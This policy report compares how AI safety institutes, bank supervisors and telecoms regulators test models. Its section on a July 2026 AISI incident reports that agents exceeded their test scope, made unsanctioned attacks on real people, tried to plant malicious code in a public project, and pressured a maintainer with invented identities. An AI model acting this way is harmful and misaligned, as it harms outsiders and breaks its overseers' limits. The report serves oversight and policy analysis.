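The government said the report would become a regular publication. AISI's list of publications included no second edition by late October 2026, but several shorter pieces had updated or qualified the first. In one, AISI found that limiting how much computing a model can use in a test affects even how fast AI appears to be progressing. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Tight limits lower scores and undetected cheating raises them, so the percentages are more reliable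 as a trend than as exact measurements of ability.

One finding aged especially quickly. In 2025 no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in AISI's tests. By the following July, two had.

### The July 2026 incident

The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of these runs, nine of which went beyond the scope of the exercise. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press one of its maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged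 that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within about an hour they had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. They found it through general monitoring, because nobody had built a system to watch this evaluation as it ran.

The test itself partly explained this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not finish the task without going beyond its scope. The instructions also did not tell agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not say how far the agents understood that their actions were real. It conceded that it had accepted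 open internet access as a reasonable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

AISI ended default internet access in its cyber tests. It also set out to build finer controls on what agents can reach, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It also planned an independent review by METR.

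The incident also gave AISI something new to measure, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A developer can act on that finding before an agent tries the same thing on a real project. AISI had published its account of the July incident by early August, although, as the Commons committee pointed out, nobody in the UK has a general duty to report AI incidents.

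### A published American assessment

Before CAISI stopped publishing, it produced detailed reports on foreign models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI needed no agreement with Z.ai to test the model, and finished the 21-page assessment 22 days after the release.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Overall, the model performed about as well in CAISI's tests as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In cyber security it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On these measures, it was about six months behind American closed models in general and four months behind in cyber security.

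AISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks that July. The same finding from two teams is better evidence than a finding from one, but the teams are not fully independent, because they test models jointly and share research and access under a 2024 agreement. Later in July they published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found it behind the leading American closed models in cyber security.

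CAISI described GLM-5.2's safeguards and security as mixed, which is the finding a sector regulator could use most directly. If an insurer ran the model on its own machines to save money or keep customers' data in-house, its supervisor could ask what protections the insurer had added.

### What the institutes test, and for whom

Both institutes focus on harms that worry defence and intelligence agencies, though AISI's programme is broader. The table compares AISI's published work with CAISI's stated mandate.

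| Subject | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Models that deceive or evade control | Yes | Not listed |
| Influence on people's opinions | Yes | Foreign influence through rivals' models |
| Fraud | Yes, in a framework from early 2026 | Not listed |
| Quality of advice to bank customers or patients | Not a listed research area | Not listed |

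AISI's fraud framework comes closest to a financial regulator's everyday work. It measures how much text-based models can help a criminal in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios, so it covers outside threats to a bank's customers, not the bank's own use of AI.

The partners named in CAISI's mandate are the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The mandate does not name any financial or telecoms regulator, such as the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Federal Communications Commission. Because the list begins with "including", CAISI may also work with these regulators, but the mandate does not require it to.

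Narayan, the minister, told MPs and peers in February 2026 that AISI coordinates with Ofcom, the communications regulator, and often speaks to its representatives (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Narayan did not mention any right for Ofcom to see test results or request a particular test. Such contact can work well between people who know each other, but it may stop when one of them changes jobs.

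### The case for voluntary access

Narayan defended the British arrangement in the same session. In most areas, regulators check after release whether companies have complied with the law, as they do for other technologies. AISI works to understand the models before release and helps developers reduce the risks. Narayan called this combination "an appropriate starting position". Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, objected that Britain requires prior approval for medicines but not for AI. Narayan replied that AI is more like the internet than a medicine.

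The comparison fits many everyday uses, where the harm depends on what a firm does with the model, but it fits less well when the model itself is dangerous and regulators cannot undo its release. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so nobody can withdraw the model if testers find a serious danger a month later.

Ministers also fear losing access to the most advanced models. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thought such a law could cut Britain off from them, and that no country could pass one alone. Officials also worried that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

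A developer would lose its British customers if it refused to sell in Britain, but very little if it only stopped sending AISI early versions of its models, so the second threat is easier to carry out. But if a law made testing a condition of sale, a developer could not withhold early versions without also giving up the British market. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, also says that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

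A legal duty would still not secure everything that goodwill does. It could require a company to hand over a model, but it would be harder to legally require its engineers to help AISI understand an odd result. But goodwill may fail even if no new law is passed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the early access AISI relies on has already been under threat. The Commons committee observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

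### Where compulsory testing stands

In early December 2026 Britain did not require models to be tested before release, and the government was not proposing to, though its position had moved during the year. In July Narayan said that legislation could eventually form part of the approach. In October the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that month that ministers would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its wider regime. The authorities would learn about failures through such reports, but AISI would not gain a right to test models.

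Pressure for such a right grew in the autumn. In November the Commons committee listed ten gaps in British AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers over access to models and the lack of any power to halt a deployment. On 5 December, the day before Reynolds spoke, Metreweli called for independent testing before commercial release to become an established requirement, including for open-weight models. The government prefers to seek common international safeguards through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the option of acting before those talks finish.

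Any compulsory scheme would have to define what it tests. eWeek notes that the law could cover only the underlying model, or also an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection. This choice affects what a test can detect. In the July incident, the agents relied on internet access that AISI had given them, and a test of the same models without it would have missed the behaviour.

In the United States, reports in early May 2026 suggested that the Trump administration was considering pre-release clearance of new models. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, created a voluntary scheme instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. National security agencies build a classified test of cyber ability, and a model that reaches the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating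 developers for up to 30 days' access to the model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation objects that no outsider could catch a mistake. It suggests that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money, should check the assessments. This would add time and cost but provide a second opinion without making the test public.

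The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use. At the end of September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a further pact with Trump that calls for outside auditors to check the companies' controls. According to TechSpot, the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, and the pact mentions no penalty for breaking it.

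American testing has therefore remained voluntary while becoming more secret. CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, and until the summer a bank supervisor could read some of them online. The same supervisor could read the results of the new cyber tests only if it had staff with security clearance and an agency was willing to share them.

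## How bank supervisors examine models

Bank supervisors were judging models long before Britain or the United States had an institute to test AI, mostly without running their own tests. The bank has to show that its models work, and the supervisor inspects the evidence. Because the bank does most of the work, a few specialists can cover a large industry. The method would suit AI too, if a bank could produce the same kind of evidence about a model it did not build.

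A large bank may run thousands of quantitative models, which help it decide who gets a loan, spot fraud or calculate how much capital it needs. Model risk management is the set of controls the bank uses to check that these models are sound and properly used. The developers test and document a model, and a separate team of validators then looks for flaws. The supervisor's specialists inspect both teams' work.

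The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described this method in joint guidance issued in April 2011, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. The central idea was "effective challenge", which requires validators to be independent of the developers, understand the model, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A validator whose bonus depends on how many loans the model approves does not meet this standard, however skilled they are.

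### A model that predicts default

Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate the chance p that a borrower will stop repaying within a year:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −4.5 + 0.8m + 2d

Here m is the number of payments the borrower has recently missed, and d is the share of income spent on debt. For a borrower who has missed no payments and spends 30% of income on debt, z is −3.9 and p is about 2%. Two missed payments raise p to about 9%.

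Validators start with a conceptual review, in which they check whether the model makes sense. In this model, missed payments and heavy debts both raise the predicted risk, as they should. The validators also examine the data behind the model, because a model built only on loans from years of low unemployment is a poor guide to a recession. They also check that the bank's live system records missed payments in the same way as in the old data.

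They then compare forecasts with outcomes. Suppose the model gave each of 2,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, for a forecast of 40 defaults, but 58 occurred. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 6.3. The 58 defaults are nearly three standard deviations above the forecast, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

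However, borrowers do not default independently, because a recession or a factory closure affects many of them at once. The validators would look at earlier years and other groups of borrowers before deciding whether the model was wrong or the year was unusually bad. Either way, if each borrower owed £10,000 and the bank lost 45% of the debt on each default, it lost £261,000 instead of the £180,000 it expected.

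A bank can keep using a flawed model if it limits how the model is used. For example, validators might allow a lending model only for salaried borrowers because the data contained few self-employed people. They might also require an employee to decide on large loans, and tell the bank to treat a forecast of 2% as 3% until the developers fix the model.

The supervisor's specialist usually begins with the validators' report, to learn what they tested, which faults they found, whether anyone fixed them and whether lending staff respect the model's limits. The specialist can also compare a sample of loan files with the data or ask the bank to repeat a test. In Europe, a bank needs the supervisor's permission to calculate its capital requirement with its own model, so the supervisor can refuse the model or require more capital. A bank supervisor can demand the code, the data and a meeting with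 the people who built the model, whereas AISI has to negotiate with a developer for access.

### The European Central Bank's review

The largest trial of the method took place in the euro area. The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the area's biggest banks in 2014. It inherited models that national supervisors had approved to different standards, so two banks with similar loans could report quite different levels of risk. The ECB responded with the Targeted Review of Internal Models, which covered the models that banks used to calculate their capital requirements.

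Teams of ECB and national staff carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, mostly between 2017 and 2019. In its final report, from April 2021, the ECB counted more than 5,800 findings. The resulting decisions increased the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total that determines how much capital they need, by about €275 billion, or about 12% for the models under review. At the international minimum capital requirement of 8%, that meant about €22 billion of extra capital.

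All of these banks had validators, and supervisors had already approved the models. Outside teams still found so much that there is strong evidence someone needs to check the banks' own checks. The findings are weaker evidence of how wrong the models were, because supervisors also ask for extra capital where data are thin, even if the forecast may be right. The ECB concluded that the banks could keep using their models once they had dealt with the findings.

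The review took about five years from its start to the final report. That is tolerable for credit models, which banks change slowly. A bank that used a general-purpose model to handle complaints could replace it several times in that time.

### What the OCC missed at JPMorgan

The method had failed badly in the United States the year after the 2011 guidance. JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on a large portfolio of credit derivatives, whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. The press called one of the office's London traders the "London Whale" because of the size of the positions. In March 2013 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its inquiry into what the bank and the OCC had known.

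One of the bank's trading limits used value at risk, an estimate of the most that a portfolio should lose on 95 days out of 100. In January 2012 the office's trades helped push the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row, and the bank temporarily raised the limit. Near the end of the month it adopted a new model for the office, which cut the office's estimated value at risk overnight from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, and the traders kept adding to their positions. The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

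JPMorgan's investigation found that staff had run the new model through a series of spreadsheets and copied figures between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the developer had meant to use their average. This halved the result and made markets look less volatile than they were.

The OCC had about 65 examiners stationed at the bank. According to the Senate inquiry, JPMorgan told them in January about the breach and about a new model that would cut the measure by nearly half, and they did not ask why. They also failed to notice that some of the office's routine reports had stopped arriving. The inquiry also blamed the bank for withholding information from the OCC. In May JPMorgan dropped the new model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

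Only a specialist with access to the files could have found the error in the spreadsheet, but any examiner could have asked why the measured risk had halved while the positions were growing. The OCC had plenty of people at the bank and had received the warning, so more specialists would have helped only if someone had sent them to examine the model.

A supervisor could use the same kind of warning with AI. If a bank's refunds fall by a fifth in the week after a supplier updates its model, the supervisor can ask for an explanation without understanding how the model works. To do this, it needs the refund figures and the date of the update.

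### When the model comes from a supplier

The bank's validators can apply some of the steps they used on the credit model to the general-purpose model in the complaints system, but others do not work on it.

| Step | The bank's own credit model | A general-purpose model from a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual review | Validators can read the formula and examine the data | They can review the bank's instructions and software, but usually not the training data or the weights |
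| Comparison with outcomes | A borrower defaults or does not | People have to judge many of the results |
| Control of changes | The bank decides when to change the model | The supplier may update or withdraw it |
| Limits on use | The bank sets them | The bank sets them |

Conceptual review is weakened most, because nobody can trace a decision about a complaint through billions of parameters. With the credit model, a validator can explain a borrower's 9% chance of default by pointing to two missed payments. Secrecy is only part of the problem. A bank that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would have every parameter and still could not work out from them why the model made a particular decision.

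Under the 2011 guidance, supervisors expected a bank that bought a model to get evidence from the seller about how the model worked and how well it had performed. A company that sells credit scores depends on banks and has good reason to provide this evidence. An AI company sells to customers in every industry and can more easily turn down one bank's request. Even a willing developer may have little evidence about how well its model handles overdraft complaints. Supervisors also have limited powers over suppliers, which makes the evidence harder to get.

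Comparing the model with outcomes is still possible, though it takes more labour. Suppose the bank gives the model 1,000 old complaints, and the model sorts 930 of them into the same categories as the staff did. That is 93% agreement, with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. But only 20 of the complaints came from bereaved customers, and the model misfiled five of those. This suggests an error rate of 25%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. The bank needs more complaints from bereaved customers to narrow that range, and it may not have them.

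The staff's old decisions may also be wrong, so a mismatch with them is not always the model's error. Draft letters are even harder to assess, because no later event shows whether a letter was good or bad, and experienced staff have to mark them. Some errors will never be found because the customer gives up. Lenders already have a similar gap in their data, since a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

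Each result applies only to the version the bank tested. The supplier may let the bank keep that version for a time, but will eventually withdraw it. Running the bank's 1,000 complaints through the replacement then takes little computing, but employees still have to examine the cases where the answers changed. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, validators also have to repeat tests they would have run once on the credit model.

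Limits on use hold up best because they depend least on the supplier. The bank can decide which records the software passes to the model, cap any automatic refund at £50, and require an employee to approve every letter. If the model never receives other customers' records, hidden instructions in a letter cannot make it reveal them. Human approval is less dependable, because an employee who has seen 200 good drafts in a row may not read the next one carefully.

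### The American guidance and its replacement

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI acts with some independence. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said such models were excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

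For other models the method is largely the same, and the agencies kept the sections on development, validation, comparison with outcomes, governance and products from suppliers. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a move toward more flexible principles, with a narrower definition of a model. A model is now a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software that does not use such a theory. Although much of the damage in JPMorgan's case came from simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet, its value-at-risk model would still qualify because it was statistical.

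The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also said that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to comply with it. An examiner who objects to the credit-default model therefore has to show what is wrong with the bank's practice, not just that it departs from the guidance.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* acknowledges that applying the old framework rigidly to large language models had slowed their careful use, but objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it. Banks must still operate safely and soundly, so examiners would keep asking how a bank monitors its generative AI and who challenges it. The bank would have more freedom in how it answers but would know less about what the examiner would accept.

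In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations. According to The Financial Express's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, they asked questions in writing and in conversation, and were trying to understand how banks used the technology before prescribing anything. By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

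State regulators gave examiners written help before the OCC did. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Many of these banks are small and unlikely to have a team of validators who could analyze a general-purpose model in depth, so examiners may find little independent validation to inspect.

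In April the three federal agencies also promised a formal request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". It would have let banks, suppliers and others describe what they can and cannot validate. The OCC normally announces joint requests in its bulletins and news releases, but OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists no such request up to 2 December, and OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026) lists none up to 18 November. The agencies had therefore probably still not issued it more than seven months later.

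The agencies proposed new guidance on suppliers in September and extended the comment period in November. The OCC presented the proposal as a way to reduce the burden on banks. The proposal could matter more for general-purpose models than the April guidance does, because suppliers hold most of the evidence that a bank's validators lack.

### What OCC examiners look for

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, which the agency now calls super intelligence, or SI. The framework is meant mainly for generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance still applies to other models. The OCC wrote it with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved the text.

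Under the framework, examiners inspect the bank's controls and do not test the model. The OCC divides the subject into 16 components, including governance, privacy, cyber security and suppliers. Testing is another component, in a group called assurance, which covers evidence that the bank's controls continue to work. The bank produces that evidence and the examiner judges it, as with a credit model.

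Morrison Foerster's client note *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) covers most of the components, which are fairly easy to apply to the complaints system. The bank might write down what the system is for, which records it may read and when an employee must step in. It might then rate the possible harm, taking into account whether a mistake can be undone. For example, the bank can reverse a wrongly refused refund but not the release of account details to a stranger.

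The examiner would also look at what employees do. The OCC calls an employee who approves each letter before it goes out a human in the loop. A human on the loop watches the system at work and must be able to intervene in practice. Monitoring can cover average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, and a bank would need this to notice the misfiled complaints from bereaved customers. Internal reports can include concentrations, so a bank might record how many of its systems depend on the same supplier, which would give the OCC part of the evidence about shared reliance.

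Examiners are to look more closely where a failure would do more harm. The OCC suggests that banks can rate a system by its consequences, its freedom to act and the degree of human oversight, regardless of its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This approach is sensible and spares examiners from measuring a model's abilities, but it assumes that the limits on a system hold. Agents in AISI's July tests exceeded their limits, and a more capable agent may find ways around a limit that would have stopped a weaker one. A bank that gives an agent broad access to its network would need to know about such abilities, and its examiner could learn about them only from the bank, the developer or a testing body.

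The framework also lets banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to models that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating. The OCC recognises the main difficulties with bought models but leaves each bank and examiner to decide how much testing is enough, so two examiners could reach different conclusions from the same 1,000 test complaints.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and that banks need not assess themselves against it. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. The OCC plans to revise the framework regularly as the technology changes and as banks and others give feedback.

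An examiner who finds a serious fault therefore has to rely on more general powers, which have also changed. In August the banking agencies issued a final rule on unsafe practices and "matters requiring attention", the formal findings examiners use to require a bank to correct something. The agencies announced the rule as a way to prioritise material financial risks. In October, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for criticising banks. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI. A higher bar could also matter for the complaints system. A fault that cost 5,000 customers $30 each would total $150,000, which is immaterial to a large bank's finances, but the loss would matter to some of the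 customers.

### British principles and live testing

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) ordinary rules for models can cover generative AI. Its model-risk principles, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. They cover model identification and ranking, governance, development and use, independent validation, and what to do when a model performs poorly. The PRA's definition of a model allows qualitative output, so it can include a language model that sorts letters. The American definition requires a quantitative estimate, and the American agencies also expressly excluded generative AI.

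The principles apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, which leaves out many smaller firms. These banks must make a senior manager responsible for model risk. This gives a PRA supervisor an advantage over an OCC examiner, because the supervisor can ask a named person why the bank trusts a model. But the requirement does not give the bank any more information about how the model works. A British validator has no more access to undisclosed training data than an American one, and may have to rely just as heavily on limits and monitoring.

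The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) comes closer to application evaluation with its AI Live Testing service. A firm brings a system that is nearly ready for customers, or already in limited use, and works out with the regulator how to test and monitor it. The first group of firms, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA mentioned complaints handling as one of the uses. Advai, a British AI testing company, provides technical support.

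This work lets the FCA see how a system treats customers, which a validation report may describe badly or leave out. Its staff also gain experience they can use when supervising other firms. But the firms volunteer, and a firm that invites the regulator to watch is probably more careful than average. The tests also examine the firm's system in its intended use, so a successful trial with a few thousand customers would probably not reveal a hidden weakness in the developer's model that only an expert attacker could find.

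The House of Commons Treasury Committee judged in January 2026 that this was not enough. It accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It called for AI-specific stress tests and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they are responsible for.

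The Bank of England replied that it had already taken steps to assess the risks and strengthen the financial system, and that it would consider the recommendations. The FCA said it would study the report. It has long resisted rules written specifically for AI, arguing that the technology changes too quickly. That is a fair argument against detailed rules, but not against a stress test, which supervisors can redesign each time they run it. They could ask every large bank what would happen if one supplier's model failed, or began to make the same mistake, at all of them on the same day.

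## How telecoms regulators obtain technical expertise

A phone company buys most of its equipment from manufacturers that its regulator does not supervise, much as a bank buys a general-purpose model from an AI company. To evaluate this equipment, telecoms regulators have taken advice from a security agency, left the testing to accredited private laboratories, or hired their own specialists. Some governments have also made their telecoms regulator the national hub for AI, to help other regulators as well.

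### Advice from a security agency

In Britain, Ofcom enforces the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which requires telecoms companies to protect their networks against attack. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover. Much of the technical knowledge behind the rules comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ that studies how attackers work but has no power to fine companies.

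A code of practice turns that knowledge into measures Ofcom can check. Attackers often try to enter a network through the computers engineers use to manage it, so under the code, large operators should give engineers dedicated, locked-down machines for this work. An Ofcom official can ask how many engineers still use an ordinary laptop without knowing which foreign intelligence service has tried the attack. Ofcom can also require an operator to carry out specified tests, and can charge it for the cost of an assessment.

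Ofcom relied on other bodies in the same way when it responded to a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview. After AISI published its tests of the model in April 2026, Ofcom's infrastructure director wrote to operators of essential services, citing AISI's results and telling the operators to assess the risk to themselves (Black, 2026, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*). He referred them to the NCSC's guidance and Cyber Assessment Framework for how to address that risk.

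Ofcom could send this letter within weeks because it did not have to test the model. But AISI had tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks without active defenders, which are very different from a phone company's network. Ofcom left each operator to work out which of its systems the model could break into, and a small operator may be no better at that than Ofcom. In its AI strategy for 2026/27, Ofcom (2026) said it was also asking operators how they use AI in their defences and whether Ofcom's rules make that harder.

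### The Huawei evaluation centre

For equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, the NCSC could draw on a laboratory that Huawei itself paid for. British networks had bought Huawei equipment since the mid-2000s, and the government worried that China could use the equipment to spy on them or shut them down. Under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021), a Huawei subsidiary owned the centre.

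The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre had a few dozen specialists, who were legally Huawei's employees but held high-level British security clearance. They examined the source code and hardware of Huawei products in British networks and reported the flaws they found. Few outside testers of general-purpose AI models have had comparable access.

In 2013 the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, because it employed the staff of the centre that evaluated the security of its equipment. The government kept the staff on Huawei's payroll but gave GCHQ a leading role in senior appointments, and in 2014 it set up an oversight board. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, whose members came from government, Huawei and the phone companies. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

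The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report* concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment were sufficiently mitigated. The board's *2016 Annual Report* reached the same conclusion. Two years later, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, offered "only limited assurance", though it also found that the centre had done the technical work the NCSC required.

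One reason was that the centre could not prove it was examining the right code. Programmers write source code, and a build process translates it into the binary file that runs on the equipment. If the process is repeatable, testers can build the file themselves and compare it, bit by bit, with the one in use. Huawei's process was not reliably repeatable, so the centre could not know whether its conclusions about a product's source code applied to the product in the network.

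Another reason was the quality of the code. In 2019 the board reported that the software of a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. When someone finds a flaw in OpenSSL, the manufacturer has to fix every affected copy, because missing one can leave the equipment open to attack. The same software contained more than 5,600 calls to functions that copy data in memory. More than 600 of those calls, about 11%, broke Huawei's own coding rules by using unsafe versions that can let an attacker overwrite other data.

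*UK Government Issues Report* (2019), a note by the law firm Skadden, quotes the board's finding of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. According to Li and Soo in the South China Morning Post, the board's report ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause. That was only partly reassuring, since an attacker can use an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one.

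The centre itself seems to have worked well, but finding more flaws could not make a badly built product safe. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* says that in the 2020 report the NCSC found the centre's capability had improved and Ernst & Young had no major concern about its independence. The board still offered only limited assurance. Converge Digest noted that the same report disclosed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, and that the board had seen nothing to give it confidence in Huawei's plan to repair its engineering.

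In July 2020 the government told networks to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new American sanctions, which cut Huawei off from chips it relied on and forced it to redesign its products. The NCSC did not think it could manage the risk of the redesigned equipment. Ten years of inspections had informed ministers, but the sanctions did more to settle the matter.

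A testing body with full access to an AI company would face a version of the build problem. A developer could publish a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does, to prove that it was running the same weights the testers examined. But a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, filters and tools, which the developer can change every day. Nobody can yet read a model's weights the way the centre's staff could read Huawei's code, even though that code was bad.

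### Private laboratories and the FCC

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) needs far fewer testers, because private companies test radio equipment for it. A manufacturer that wants to sell a new Wi-Fi router in the United States, for example, pays an accredited laboratory to measure the router's radio signals. It then sends the results to a telecommunication certification body, a private organisation that the FCC recognises. If the results meet the FCC's limits, the certification body approves the router and lists it in the FCC's public database. The certification body must also test a sample of the products it has approved after they go on sale.

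The FCC writes the limits and explains how to measure against them. Its laboratory in Maryland advises on new technology, and the FCC can withdraw an approval. Manufacturers of products that are less likely to interfere with other equipment, such as many computer accessories, can usually declare compliance themselves and keep the evidence.

Private testing works because the FCC's rules define compliance by a measurement. At 500 megahertz, for example, stray signals from a household device may not exceed 200 microvolts per metre at a distance of three metres. If a laboratory tests a router and measures 150, the router passes at that frequency. Another competent laboratory should get nearly the same result, so the FCC can check one private tester's work against another's.

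The laboratory also knows roughly where to look for the worst result. It can set the router to full power and test it at the bottom, middle and top of each band. Nobody has an equivalent short list for a language model. A vocabulary of only 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Most are gibberish, but the tester does not know which of the rest will make the model reveal a customer's records.

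The FCC can also publish its limits without making its tests less useful, because a manufacturer still has to reduce its router's radio emissions to pass. By contrast, an AI developer that knows the exact questions in a safety test can train its model to answer them well without improving its answers to similar questions. A regulator would therefore have to keep some questions secret and replace them often, which makes results from different laboratories or years harder to compare.

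Accredited laboratories could still do some of the work on AI applications. A regulator might require a bank's chatbot to state the overdraft rules correctly in response to at least 990 of 1,000 new questions, and a private laboratory could check that. But the test covers only what the regulator thought to ask about, so a chatbot could answer every question correctly and still follow an instruction hidden in a customer's letter.

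Private testing has a conflict of interest too, since the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory. The FCC has recently been more concerned about who owns the laboratories. In 2025 it estimated that about three quarters of electronics were tested in China. In May that year it voted to stop recognising laboratories and certification bodies controlled by companies or governments it regards as security threats.

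The FCC's treatment of Huawei shows the limits of certification. In November 2022 it stopped approving new equipment from Huawei and some other Chinese companies that it judged a danger to national security. Radio measurements could not have settled whether they were a danger, because a router with a back door can meet every emission limit. The FCC based its decision on the manufacturer, whereas the British centre had spent years trying to evaluate the equipment itself.

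### Ofcom's own specialists

Ofcom has had to expand its team since the Online Safety Act 2023 made it responsible for how social media, search and pornography services handle illegal and harmful content. In mid-2025 it counted more than 100 technology experts, including around 60 in AI, many of whom had developed AI tools. Ofcom's July reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), reports 27 staff in data science and data analyst roles. The figures cover different groups, and "AI expert" has no fixed meaning, so neither shows how many people could test a general-purpose model.

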